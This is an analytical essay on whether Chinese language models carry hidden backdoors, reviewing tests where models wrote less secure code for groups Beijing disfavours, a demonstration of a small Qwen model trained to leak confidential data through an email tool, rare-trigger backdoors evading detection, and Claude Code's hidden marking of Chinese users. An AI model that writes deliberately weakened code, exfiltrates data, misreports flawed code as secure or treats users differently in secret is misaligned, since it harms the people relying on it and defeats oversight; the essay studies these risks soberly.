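The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, comes closer to alleging intent. Its policy brief *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) discusses CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned groups such as Uyghurs or Falun Gong. FDD writes that Chinese models not only follow the party line but "act on it". CrowdStrike's researchers were more cautious. They said it "seems unlikely" that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code, as quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*.

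### Booz Allen's case for a ban

Booz Allen, an American company that sells technology to defence and security agencies, reached a stricter policy conclusion than the House committees. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and one American model on programming tasks. It reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the American government. The testers saw no model insert a backdoor, and the company conceded that it could not prove anyone had caused the flaws on purpose.

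Booz Allen still recommends that the government ban "untrusted" models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure, and block Chinese models by default. It says "AI models that cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable" do not belong in the software supply chain for these systems. The company argues that the government can already restrict models by country of origin under its powers over supply-chain risk, and that China in practice keeps American models out of its own government. It suggests a looser rule for ordinary businesses, which should keep foreign models it considers untrusted away from sensitive programming unless someone has tested them independently, a contract controls their use and the business monitors them continuously.

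Taken literally, the principle would exclude American models too, because nobody can test every input to Claude or GPT any more than to Qwen. Booz Allen avoids this by telling high-risk users to choose American or allied models with "accountable vendors". A buyer who cannot inspect the model can at least know who made it and hold that company responsible. This is a reasonable rule for a weapons contractor, but its justification depends far more on the vendor's accountability than on the test results. Booz Allen names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the exception among the Chinese models and the best performer, but its ban would cover Kimi as well. Booz Allen also objects to Kimi because it refused programming tasks on subjects Beijing restricts.

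Booz Allen would profit from the policy it recommends. The same document calls for better ways to evaluate foreign models, a service the company offers, and advertises the company's testing platform.

### Censorship as a separate matter

Analysts who treat censorship and sabotage as separate issues note that Chinese regulators want models to protect the party's image in front of a domestic audience. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, describes instructions that China Media Project found while investigating how Qwen3 handles questions about China. They include "Keep the answer positive and constructive" and an order to focus on China's achievements. The instructions come from the model's own account rather than a company document, but they are consistent with the tests in TC260's guidance. A developer would not do better on any of those tests by having its model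 put an exploitable login page into an American agency's website.

Some of the political slant also appears in models from American developers. Fortune reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English, and few people would take that as a sign that OpenAI or Anthropic plants backdoors.

The public record also supports this side. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises reporting by Viola Zhou for Rest of World, a magazine about technology outside the West. Zhou found that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model as of August 2026, although American officials cite backdoors alongside censorship as grounds for restrictions. Researchers have examined these models closely, and confirming a backdoor would make a researcher well known, so the lack of a confirmed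 case is some evidence that there are none. That evidence is limited because nobody has a dependable way to find a backdoor with an unknown trigger in a model of this size.

Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid sabotage. They give their weights away to win users, and a single confirmed implant could drive away most of a company's foreign customers and hurt its Chinese rivals too. The House chairmen's own account supports this argument, since they describe open release as Beijing's strategy for making other countries depend on Chinese technology. Bot Mutiny cites their figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading public repository over the preceding year. The strategy works only while foreigners trust the models enough to use them.

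But the state does not bear the same costs as the company, so an intelligence service that wanted one flaw in one target's software might accept a risk to Alibaba's sales that Alibaba would refuse. Wide adoption would also make an implant more useful, because more targets would be running the model. The commercial argument is therefore better evidence of what developers want than of what they would do under orders.

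### Labels instead of bans

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes planted backdoors seriously but does not treat censorship as a sign of them. In the April 2026 article that quotes the intelligence law, he calls the difficulty of checking models a problem "not about China, but about AI as a technology". Models have too many parameters to inspect, people can upload them anonymously, and no law makes anyone responsible for a poisoned one. The article cites the security firm Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A suspicious file is not necessarily a backdoor in a model's weights, but the figure shows how little models from any country are screened.

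Censorship looks more manageable. According to Shopifreaks, Fedasiuk told Rest of World that developers can train it out of a model after release and that labels can identify products built on Chinese models. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed. A model distilled from it answered that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

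This is reassuring about political answers but much less so about sabotage, because the people who retrained the model knew what to look for and could check whether it was gone. Hubinger's group showed that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place when the trainers don't know its trigger. Even known censorship can be hard to remove cleanly. In 2025 the project SpeechMap compared versions of DeepSeek's models that Microsoft and Perplexity had retrained to reduce censorship. The retraining changed little on American political speech, and Microsoft's version refused outright more often than any other DeepSeek-V3-based model in the comparison.

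Fedasiuk opposes a general ban largely for practical reasons. Dozens of websites carry copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, intermediaries can route requests to them, and a ban broad enough to be effective would also cover thousands of models adapted by people with no link to Chinese security services. Fedasiuk would instead have the Federal Trade Commission make AI providers disclose where they process and store users' data, as food companies do with nutrition labels. Fedasiuk also thinks customers who need to know should be able to find out where a base model was trained. Shopifreaks also mentions a proposal from Hussein Abbass, an AI academic at the University of New South Wales, that each country rate models for particular uses, as film boards rate films.

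In addition to labels, Fedasiuk proposes firm restrictions. Federal contractors could not use models that process data on servers in countries the government has designated as adversaries, or on servers those countries can reach. American cloud companies could distribute only models that meet minimum scores on safety tests, which would shut out many Chinese models without naming them. Fedasiuk acknowledges that users who want the cheapest model will ignore the label, and that no certificate can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor. A label would have told Cursor's customers that they were using a Moonshot model, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

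Others oppose a ban for different reasons. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, accepts that debates about the security and origin of particular models are legitimate but calls a categorical ban imprudent. Just Security describes measures American officials have floated, including a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions, warning letters from intelligence agencies and export controls, which would be a strange way to restrict imports. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy whose argument Semafor summarises, thinks safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. That argument answers the fear that data will flow to China well, but it doesn't address the fear that a model will write weak code.

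Companies have taken positions that largely match what they sell. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, have warned about their cheaper Chinese competitors. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run models, urged American companies not to fear "excellent" Chinese ones. A group of American startups, a sector that relies heavily on Chinese models, asked the White House not to restrict them.

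### What the missing training data leaves open

Nathan Lambert thinks the models are probably safe but understands why companies refuse them. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Interconnects, May 2025), he reported that many Western firms would not use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own servers, where the weights can send nothing back to their makers. Engineers tend to find this irrational, and Lambert quotes one who compared it to refusing to use a pen because it came from China.

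Lambert argues that the comparison fails because companies fear what the model will write. Keeping the weights on a private server does not remove the danger if the model writes code with a security flaw or runs commands inside the company's systems. Chinese developers cannot fully reassure a customer about this without releasing their training data. Lambert considered the models of the time "very likely" safe but added that many people expect this to change as AI becomes more important to relations between states. A large company may sensibly avoid these models if it cannot eliminate the risk and expects it to grow. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, agrees that open weights alone cannot establish that a model would never add a backdoor to the code it writes.

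Lambert's argument depends on the absence of proof, so it applies to every model with secret training data, including most American ones. It also favours OLMo, the American model that Lambert helps to build, whose developers publish their training data. Lambert admits this bias. Publishing training data would help investigators trace a suspicious behaviour back to the examples that produced it, but it would not settle whether a model had been sabotaged. An investigator would still have to find perhaps 250 poisoned documents among many millions, and confirm that the developer had released everything it used.

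### Harm whatever the cause

Suppose a model builds a website for a Tibetan charity and stores visitors' passwords without protection. An intruder can read those passwords whether someone at DeepSeek planned the flaw or political tuning accidentally made the model's code worse. The charity can leave the question of motive until after the website is fixed.

CrowdStrike's experiment fits this way of thinking because it can detect a problem without any theory of the cause. The researchers added irrelevant details to programming requests, such as that the software was for use in Tibet, and compared the results with those for the plain requests. If the model had no relevant bias, the details should not have affected the security of the code, but some of them did. CrowdStrike sells security software and so has an interest in publicising such risks. Even so, its researchers suggested that DeepSeek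 had added training steps to make its models follow the party's values, and that the weaker code might be an unintended result. CEIAS calls such an effect a "spillover" of political alignment.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defence policy, takes a similar view of the wider risks, arguing that widespread use of Chinese systems would embed security vulnerabilities and party ideology in other countries "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). Part of Booz Allen's case also belongs here, because the company wants to keep the models out of government whether or not anyone intended the flaws. Any attacker who notices an accidental weakness in the code a model writes for one kind of customer can exploit it, as with the natural trojans in the TrojAI programme.

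A buyer can't ignore motive entirely. An accidental weakness should turn up in tests about as often as it does in use, so a buyer who tests a fair sample of realistic requests can estimate the risk. Someone who planted a flaw on purpose would try to keep it from appearing in those tests and have it take effect only when it mattered. Motive also affects how a company would respond. It can retrain a model to correct an accidental weakness, or have people review the model's code more carefully, but a proven implant would be a reason to distrust everything else from that supplier.

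Someone concerned only with harm also has no reason to single out China. If only the security of the code matters, a buyer should test American and Chinese models the same way and reject whichever does worse on the buyer's own work. Banning models by country of origin requires a further assumption about the developers or their government, which brings back the question of intent.

Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Global Danger of China's State-Controlled AI Models* that the debate neglects a more obvious harm: the effect that the spread of Chinese models could have on the information people receive. Wang complains that discussion of Moonshot's Kimi K3 focused far more on competition and national security. In Wang's view, the censorship matters whether or not it predicts sabotage.

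### Where the views part

Whether open censorship predicts hidden sabotage depends mostly on what a company's obedience to the state shows. The House chairmen think a developer that lets the state dictate its models' political answers may let it dictate other things. Those who separate the two reply that obeying a published rule, which every competitor must also obey, is little evidence that a company would secretly betray its customers. Both sides can agree that the developers have the skill to carry out such sabotage.

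They also read the code experiments differently. VentureBeat described CrowdStrike's results as DeepSeek "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which suggests a purpose the researchers thought unlikely. Lawfare found the result concerning but suspected that CrowdStrike might have picked out the most egregious cases. That doubt matters most to people who set intent aside, because their whole argument depends on a reliable measurement of harm. An inflated result would also weaken the House committees' case, but they would still have their argument about who controls the developers.

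There is less disagreement about whether anyone can detect intent than the rhetoric implies. Booz Allen and CrowdStrike found no proof of intent, and Fedasiuk, Lambert and Willison all doubt that a user could rule out a hidden backdoor. They differ over who should bear the burden of proof. Booz Allen would keep a model out of sensitive work until someone shows it is trustworthy, while opponents of a ban want evidence against a particular model before the government forbids it.

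How much the censorship matters to a buyer depends on what the model is used for. Companies around the world are adopting Chinese models despite it, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, and in Interconnects Lambert doubted that many companies would care how a model handles Chinese subjects. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, few of whom are likely to ask about Falun Gong. A defence contractor who asks Qwen models for code has to either mention the American government or hide its involvement, and Booz Allen's results suggest that mentioning it could make the code worse.

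## Whether censorship makes sabotage more likely

A defence contractor considering Qwen already knows that the model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line on Xinjiang. This should make the contractor more worried about a hidden implant only to the extent that censorship is more common among sabotaged models than among others. If nearly every Chinese model is censored, sabotaged or not, then censorship is weak evidence of sabotage.

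Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 1 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here that means:

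likelihood ratio = P(censorship | sabotage) ÷ P(censorship | no sabotage)

"Sabotage" means the developer knowingly put an implant in the model, either on its own initiative or under orders. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator puts the probability of sabotage in a Chinese model at 1 per cent before looking at its political answers. Suppose also that all sabotaged Chinese models and 95 per cent of unsabotaged ones have trained-in censorship. Censorship is then 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.053, times as likely in a sabotaged model as in an unsabotaged one. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 1.053 gives a probability of about 1.05 per cent, so finding censorship raises the investigator's estimate by about a twentieth of a percentage point.

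Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is the right starting estimate, but the ratio does not depend on the starting estimate. An investigator who started at 20 per cent would end at 20.8 per cent.

The example favours the view that censorship is a warning sign, because it assumes that every sabotaged model is censored. The share of sabotaged models with censorship cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of honest models with censorship. For the ratio to reach 2, which would turn 1 per cent into about 2 per cent, at least half of the honest Chinese models would have to be uncensored. Alibaba's QwQ-32B came close to being uncensored when researchers ran it locally and counted refusals. Counting only refusals would lower the 95 per cent figure considerably, but there would then be no reason to assume that every sabotaged model refuses.

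### A cause that is already known

Statisticians call this effect explaining away. When something has two possible causes, learning that one is present makes the other less likely. For example, a passenger learns almost nothing about how cautious a driver is when the driver stops at a red light, because the law requires it and nearly everyone does it. The passenger would learn more if the driver stopped at an empty crossing with no light.

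The law also makes political censorship weak evidence of sabotage. If, in a country with no censorship rules, 2 per cent of honest developers and half of those secretly working for the government suppressed criticism of it, the likelihood ratio would be 25. Finding censorship in a model would then raise the probability of sabotage from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. In China, the same finding barely changes the estimate, because honest developers censor too.

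The rules do not directly cover weights released abroad, but an honest developer has little reason to build a separate model for export, so the rules still explain most of the censorship in those weights.

### What the censorship might still reveal

Censorship can show where a model came from when the seller has not said, as was the case with Cursor's Composer 2 before an outside developer traced it to Moonshot. Suppose an investigator thinks an unlabelled model is as likely to be Chinese as not, and puts the chance of an implant at 1 per cent for Chinese models and 0.2 per cent for others. The investigator's overall estimate for this model is then 0.6 per cent. If the model recites the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, it is very probably Chinese, and the estimate rises to nearly 1 per cent.

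The increase is real, but all of it comes from the model's origin. A label naming the country of origin would have had the same effect. A buyer who knows that Alibaba makes Qwen has already taken the origin into account, so adding the censorship would count the same fact twice. The example also assumes that an implant is five times as likely in a Chinese model. That assumption needs support from something other than the censorship, such as China's intelligence law or the state's interest in a particular target.

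A developer that censors more than the law requires is harder to excuse. GLM-4 answered accurately on most of the questions where Qwen2.5 gave propaganda, although both came from Chinese companies under the same rules. But the rules are vague, and a nervous company will go beyond the minimum to be safe. If 60 per cent of saboteurs and 40 per cent of honest developers censored heavily, heavy censorship would be 1.5 times as likely from a saboteur, which would raise a 1 per cent probability of sabotage to about 1.5 per cent. Heavy censorship might even be slight evidence of innocence. Someone who had hidden an implant in a model meant for foreigners would want them to trust it, and might avoid conspicuous propaganda because it puts them off.

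Hidden censorship is more worrying than heavy censorship, because sabotage also depends on deceiving users. A developer whose model states falsehoods about Xinjiang in a neutral tone has shown that it will mislead people who rely on the model. But the regulator's tests encourage this behaviour, which makes it weaker evidence that the developer would commit sabotage. Behaviour that the rules cannot explain, such as slanting answers only when the user appears to be a foreign official, would be much better evidence.

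The House chairmen's argument from obedience can also be put into numbers. For the state to sabotage a model through its developer, an official has to ask and the company has to agree. Suppose the chance of a request is 2 per cent and the chance of agreement is 50 per cent, so the chance of sabotage is 1 per cent. If the investigator concludes from the company's record on censorship that it would agree 90 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 1.8 per cent. The estimate cannot exceed 2 per cent, however obedient the company is, because its obedience is not evidence that an official made a request.

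So past compliance can raise the probability of sabotage as well as showing that it is possible. But the increase is available only to an investigator who had not already assumed that Chinese companies obey Chinese law. Technical skill adds even less. Kaplan used a desktop computer and about 200 training examples to make a very small Qwen model leak drug research. When a conversation included confidential compound data, the model called an email tool to send the data to an outside address and then answered the researcher's question helpfully. (The tool was a dummy, so nothing left the machine.)

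A company that obeys one government order will not necessarily obey another, as Anthropic's dealings with the American government in 2026 show. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its two newest models for everyone after a directive on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using them. The German broadcaster DW reports that the company complied despite disagreeing with the government's reasons. Earlier that year, it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A Chinese company may have much less freedom to refuse, which is the best argument for a figure like 90 per cent.

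### What a clean search is worth

The value of the clean public record on Chinese models depends on how often a search would find an implant that was really there.

Suppose again that the starting probability is 1 per cent, and that a team examines the model with a method that finds 10 per cent of implants and never raises a false alarm. A clean result is certain if the model is honest and 90 per cent likely if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. The probability of sabotage falls from 1 per cent to 0.90 per cent. Better searches would be worth far more:

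| Chance that the search finds an implant | Probability of sabotage after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

Many weak searches can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Ten independent searches, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding an implant, would lower the estimate to about 0.35 per cent. But if all ten teams test the usual political subjects and the implant responds to the name of one contractor, they will all miss it, and the tenth clean result will add almost no evidence.

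The clean record is therefore much better evidence against backdoors with common triggers than against those with rare ones. A backdoor that responded to a common phrase, or to any mention of the American government, would have had many chances to activate in front of someone who noticed, while one that requires a rare combination of circumstances could go undetected through years of use.

Kaplan describes a case from cryptography in which a suspected backdoor took years to confirm. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, designed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST approved in 2006. Anyone who knew a secret number linking two of the generator's constants could see about 32 bytes of its output and predict everything it produced next. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible, but the first sign that it was real came in 2013,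 in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. During those six years, experts knew exactly where to look, and the algorithm was public and vastly simpler than a language model.

### Whether foreignness is what matters

Dual_EC_DRBG was an American design that American companies shipped to their own customers. Reuters reported that RSA, an American security company, had received $10 million to make it the default in one of its products. Kaplan concludes that China is "just the best-documented case, not a special one", and that the same suspicion applies to any lab that releases weights. Kaplan's company sells software that monitors what AI agents do on a user's machine, so it benefits from suspicion of every model, but the history supports the conclusion.

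In July 2026 the Chinese government made much the same accusation against an American company, Anthropic, over its programming assistant Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a remote server. *工信部：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患，危害严重*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reproduces the notice from the industry ministry's vulnerability database. The notice warns of a "security backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 that could send users' location, identity and other sensitive information to a remote server without their consent. It tells organisations to uninstall those versions or upgrade to one without the code.

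Claude Code contained hidden code, and a developer who had examined the program published the relevant functions about a week before the notice, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026). Claude Code puts the current date into the system prompt, in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." If the user had redirected the program away from Anthropic's address, it checked whether the computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time, and if so replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. It also compared the new address with a list of Chinese companies and known resellers, and with keywords such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". Depending on the result, it used one of four nearly identical apostrophes.

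This marker could distinguish at most eight cases, far less than the notice implies. A programmer in Shanghai who connected to Anthropic directly would have sent the ordinary sentence. But the company had tried to hide the check. It scrambled the lists, and The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the release notes for the April version that introduced the check did not mention it.

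Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the check "an experiment" meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and said the team was removing it. Distillation was a real concern for Anthropic, whose *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company replied to the notice by saying that users in China had never had permission to use the product. Although this explains why Anthropic wanted to find those users, it doesn't explain why the company looked for them in secret.

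Alibaba had already responded as a cautious buyer might. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reported on 3 July that the company had put Claude Code on its list of high-risk software. But Alibaba was hardly neutral. Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that Anthropic had accused people linked to Alibaba of using some 25,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and that the company told its staff to switch to Alibaba's own coding assistant.

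The check was deliberate, hidden and active only under certain conditions, so it had three features of a backdoor. But it did not give anyone control of a user's computer or make Claude write worse code. Thereallo thought it a strange choice for a tool that requires so much trust, but called it "not a malicious feature". The check was also in the client program, not in the model's weights, so an outsider could read the code and list exactly what triggered it, which nobody can do with the weights of Claude or Qwen. Even so, almost three months passed before anyone exposed it.

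This is stronger evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a Chinese company's work than Qwen's censorship is that Qwen might sabotage an American company's. No known legal requirement explains why Anthropic hid the check, but its commercial motive explains much of the secrecy. As Thereallo points out, anyone who knew about the check could defeat it by changing a setting, so it was useful only while it stayed secret. Marking suspected resellers is very different from planting flaws in customers' software. But the episode shows that a developer, in this case an American one, may secretly treat some users differently because of where they seem to be.

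Which country counts as foreign depends on the buyer. A model's foreign origin matters when someone with power over its developer has a reason to harm that buyer. An American weapons contractor using a Chinese model has good grounds to think someone does, as does a Chinese ministry using an American one. A hotel in Portugal has little reason to think either government would want to sabotage its booking system.

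## Experiments on code written for people Beijing opposes

Three companies have tested whether Chinese models write less secure code when the customer is someone the Chinese government opposes. CrowdStrike published its results in November 2025, Booz Allen in June 2026, and Hirundo, a company that retrains models to remove unwanted behaviour, in October 2026. Each company asked a model for the same program many times, changed only the description of who it was for, and counted the security flaws. All three found a difference. The evidence in each case is weaker than the headline figure suggests, though most of the results point in the same direction.

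### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, including databases, web development and cryptography. Its system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added phrases to the end. Some phrases described an organisation, such as a healthcare provider or a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers. Others gave a place or a group, such as the USA, Taiwan, Tibet, Uyghurs, Falun Gong or Islamic State. A prompt might therefore end "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". (Industrial control systems run machinery in places such as factories and power stations.)

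The researchers tested 121 combinations, including the prompt with nothing added. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they sent each of the 50 tasks five times with each combination, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the full 671-billion-parameter version of R1 from its published weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the answers.

Another language model judged each answer, scoring it from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. The 9 per cent error rate is about as large as the effect the company reported. If the errors are equally common whoever the customer is, they will tend to hide a real difference and won't create a false one. It would be a bigger problem if the model gave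 code worse scores because it contained the word "Uyghurs", and CrowdStrike does not report the model's accuracy for each group separately.

With the plain prompt, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code.

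R1 also refused 45 per cent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In one reasoning trace, it called Falun Gong "a sensitive group", considered whether helping might be against policy, and planned the program anyway, but then refused the request.

CrowdStrike gives two examples. In the first, the researchers asked for a program to process PayPal payments, and R1 wrote a secure one for the plain prompt. When the prompt said the program was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data unsafely and wrote invalid PHP, the programming language requested, but told the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices. In the second, R1 built a website for Uyghurs with a sign-up page and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could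 open the panel and read the users' data. The researchers repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

The website is a vivid example but a poor measurement, because its prompt combined several phrases that the researchers already knew had an effect, and they published no counts for the football club.

### How strong the Tibet result is

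CrowdStrike describes several differences as statistically significant without giving the test results. Its published numbers allow a rough check, which is not the company's own. Each combination produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the comparison is between 19 per cent of 250 and 27.2 per cent of 250:

z = (0.272 − 0.190) ÷ √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) = 0.082 ÷ 0.0377 ≈ 2.2

The number 0.231 is the rate for both sets of answers combined, and 0.769 is 1 minus that rate. The result, z, is the difference between the two rates divided by the variation that chance would typically produce. For a single comparison chosen in advance, researchers usually want z above 1.96, because chance alone produces a value at least that far from zero only 5 per cent of the time.

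CrowdStrike had 120 combinations to compare with the plain prompt. If none of them had an effect, three or four would still differ from it by this much through luck. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which raises the required z to about 3.5. The Tibet figure falls well short of that, and its z would be only about 3 even if the researchers had measured the plain prompt's 19 per cent without error.

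The calculation also wrongly treats the 250 answers as independent. Five attempts at one task tend to share mistakes, so they provide less information than attempts at five different tasks. However, both sides of the comparison used the same 50 tasks, so comparing them task by task could remove some of the noise.

Pooling the answers would help more. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 named organisations, 12 general settings and nine places or groups, if "none" counts as an option in each of the last two. Combining every general setting with every place or group, and testing the named organisations alone, gives the total of 121 (12 × 9 + 13). If the researchers did that, Tibet appeared in 12 combinations and 3,000 answers. With 3,000 answers on each side, a rise from 19 to 22 per cent would give a z of about 2.9, which would stay significant after correcting for the eight places and groups. CrowdStrike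 may have pooled its data like this before calling Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significant, but it does not describe the test it used.

The plain prompt is also the wrong baseline for this example, because it mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report on the experiment from September 2025, two months before CrowdStrike's full account. The Post report gives a rate of 22.8 per cent for industrial control systems when no place or group is mentioned. If the scoring was the same, the industrial setting accounts for nearly half of the 8.2-point rise, and Tibet for the other 4.4 points. Chance could easily produce that 4.4-point difference (z is about 1.1).

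The same report has a much stronger result for Islamic State. When the group was to run the control system, 42.1 per cent of the answers were unsafe. R1 refused 61 per cent of requests for Islamic State, so perhaps only 98 of the 250 answers contained any code, but z is still about 3.6, which passes even the strict correction. However, this drop in code quality, the largest published for R1, was for a group that is an enemy of nearly every government and that Western models refuse to help at all.

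CrowdStrike also reports that a smaller model, built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers, had much the same biases in its code, and often stronger ones. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's distilled models almost never refused political questions in English. If both findings are right, a model can lose most of the refusals and still write the weaker code, so refusals would be a poor guide to which models write it. However, CrowdStrike published no figures for the smaller model, and Frank's results suggest that distilled models can keep an official slant in Chinese.

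### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen ran its tests in May 2026 on four Chinese models and an American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the eight tasks were to write a new program, three were to change an existing one, and one was to audit the security of an application in which the testers had planted ten flaws. The testers used 27 versions of the system prompt, in English and Chinese, and repeated some tests up to 15 times. They scored the code with several methods, including an ordinary code scanner, a language model and a search for known bad patterns.

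The main result compares a plain prompt with one that says the code is for an American government agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20 and 5 per cent respectively. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude. Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models wrote less secure code "in general" therefore does not apply to Kimi, one of the four Chinese models it tested.

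A percentage change in a score means little without the score itself. A model that went from 1 flaw to 2.3 would show a rise of 130 per cent, while one that went from 10 to 12 would show only 20 per cent despite adding more flaws. Booz Allen does not define the unit of its score. Its technical appendix refers to Kimi's "vulnerability density", which suggests a count of flaws relative to the amount of code. A model could then improve its score by writing more code with the same number of flaws. In a webinar published with *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, Booz Allen's researchers said that Claude wrote much more code for a federal customer. They took this as a bias towards security, and it may be, but the published score cannot show whether it is.

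The testers scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, or 30 per cent. Spread evenly over five models and 27 prompts, that would be seven or eight scored runs for each model and prompt. Booz Allen repeated its key tests more often, but it does not report how many runs the figure of 130 per cent is based on, or how much the figure might vary by chance.

The appendix attributes the unscored runs to refusals. That would mean the models refused in 70 per cent of all runs, yet they refused only 35 per cent of the time on average even in a set of tasks that Booz Allen designed to be politically sensitive. Many of the unscored runs were probably tasks, such as audits, that produced no new code to score.

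In the webinar, a researcher explained that the company's test system runs more repetitions when it finds a sign of a difference. This is a sensible way to follow up a lead if the team analyses the new runs separately. If the team combines them with the original runs, any luck that made the original runs stand out stays in the average and exaggerates the effect. Booz Allen does not say whether it combined them.

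Booz Allen published vulnerability scores only for the plain prompt and the American agency. The 27 prompts also included one for a Chinese central government agency and four for harmless customers, such as a restaurant and a hobby photographer. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans, for any government, or for anyone whose identity appears in the prompt.

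The appendix also states that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning hidden entrances in the software they wrote. One of the researchers compared the code to a castle wall with no secret gate but with weak mortar. The flaws were familiar, such as poor cryptography or database queries into which an intruder could insert commands. A backdoor in the model could still cause it to write flaws like these, so the absence of hidden entrances does not rule out sabotage, though it does rule out the crudest version in the code that Booz Allen examined.

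The researchers thought the reasoning traces showed part of the cause. When a routine task mentioned a federal agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines about what Chinese policy allowed before they started on the program. In its trace for one military task, MiniMax cited a rule against such work, but it wrote the code anyway and referred to six software libraries that don't exist. This reasoning may explain some bad code, but Booz Allen had full traces only from DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, not from Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest change.

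A European researcher objected that programmers seldom tell a model whom they work for. Booz Allen replied in the webinar that they do so quite often, particularly at startups writing software for a government contract. Companies that build coding assistants also put this information in the system prompt, where programmers might never see it.

### Refusals in Booz Allen's test

To find out whether the models would help the American government at all, the testers asked for tools such as a detector for Chinese state hackers, and then for versions aimed at Russian hackers. According to the appendix, models from every Chinese vendor accepted the requests about Russia and refused those about China "in all cases".

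The refusal chart in the same appendix contradicts this. According to Help Net Security, which matched the chart's figures to the models, MiniMax refused 80 per cent of the tasks on average, Qwen3-Coder 54 per cent, Kimi 32 per cent and DeepSeek 8 per cent. DeepSeek therefore did more than nine in ten of the tasks it had supposedly always refused. The appendix also extends the pattern to "all five vendors", which would include Anthropic, although Claude refused only 2 per cent. In the webinar, a researcher said "every time or almost every time", but that doesn't fit an average of 8 per cent either, unless the company was describing only the starkest cases.

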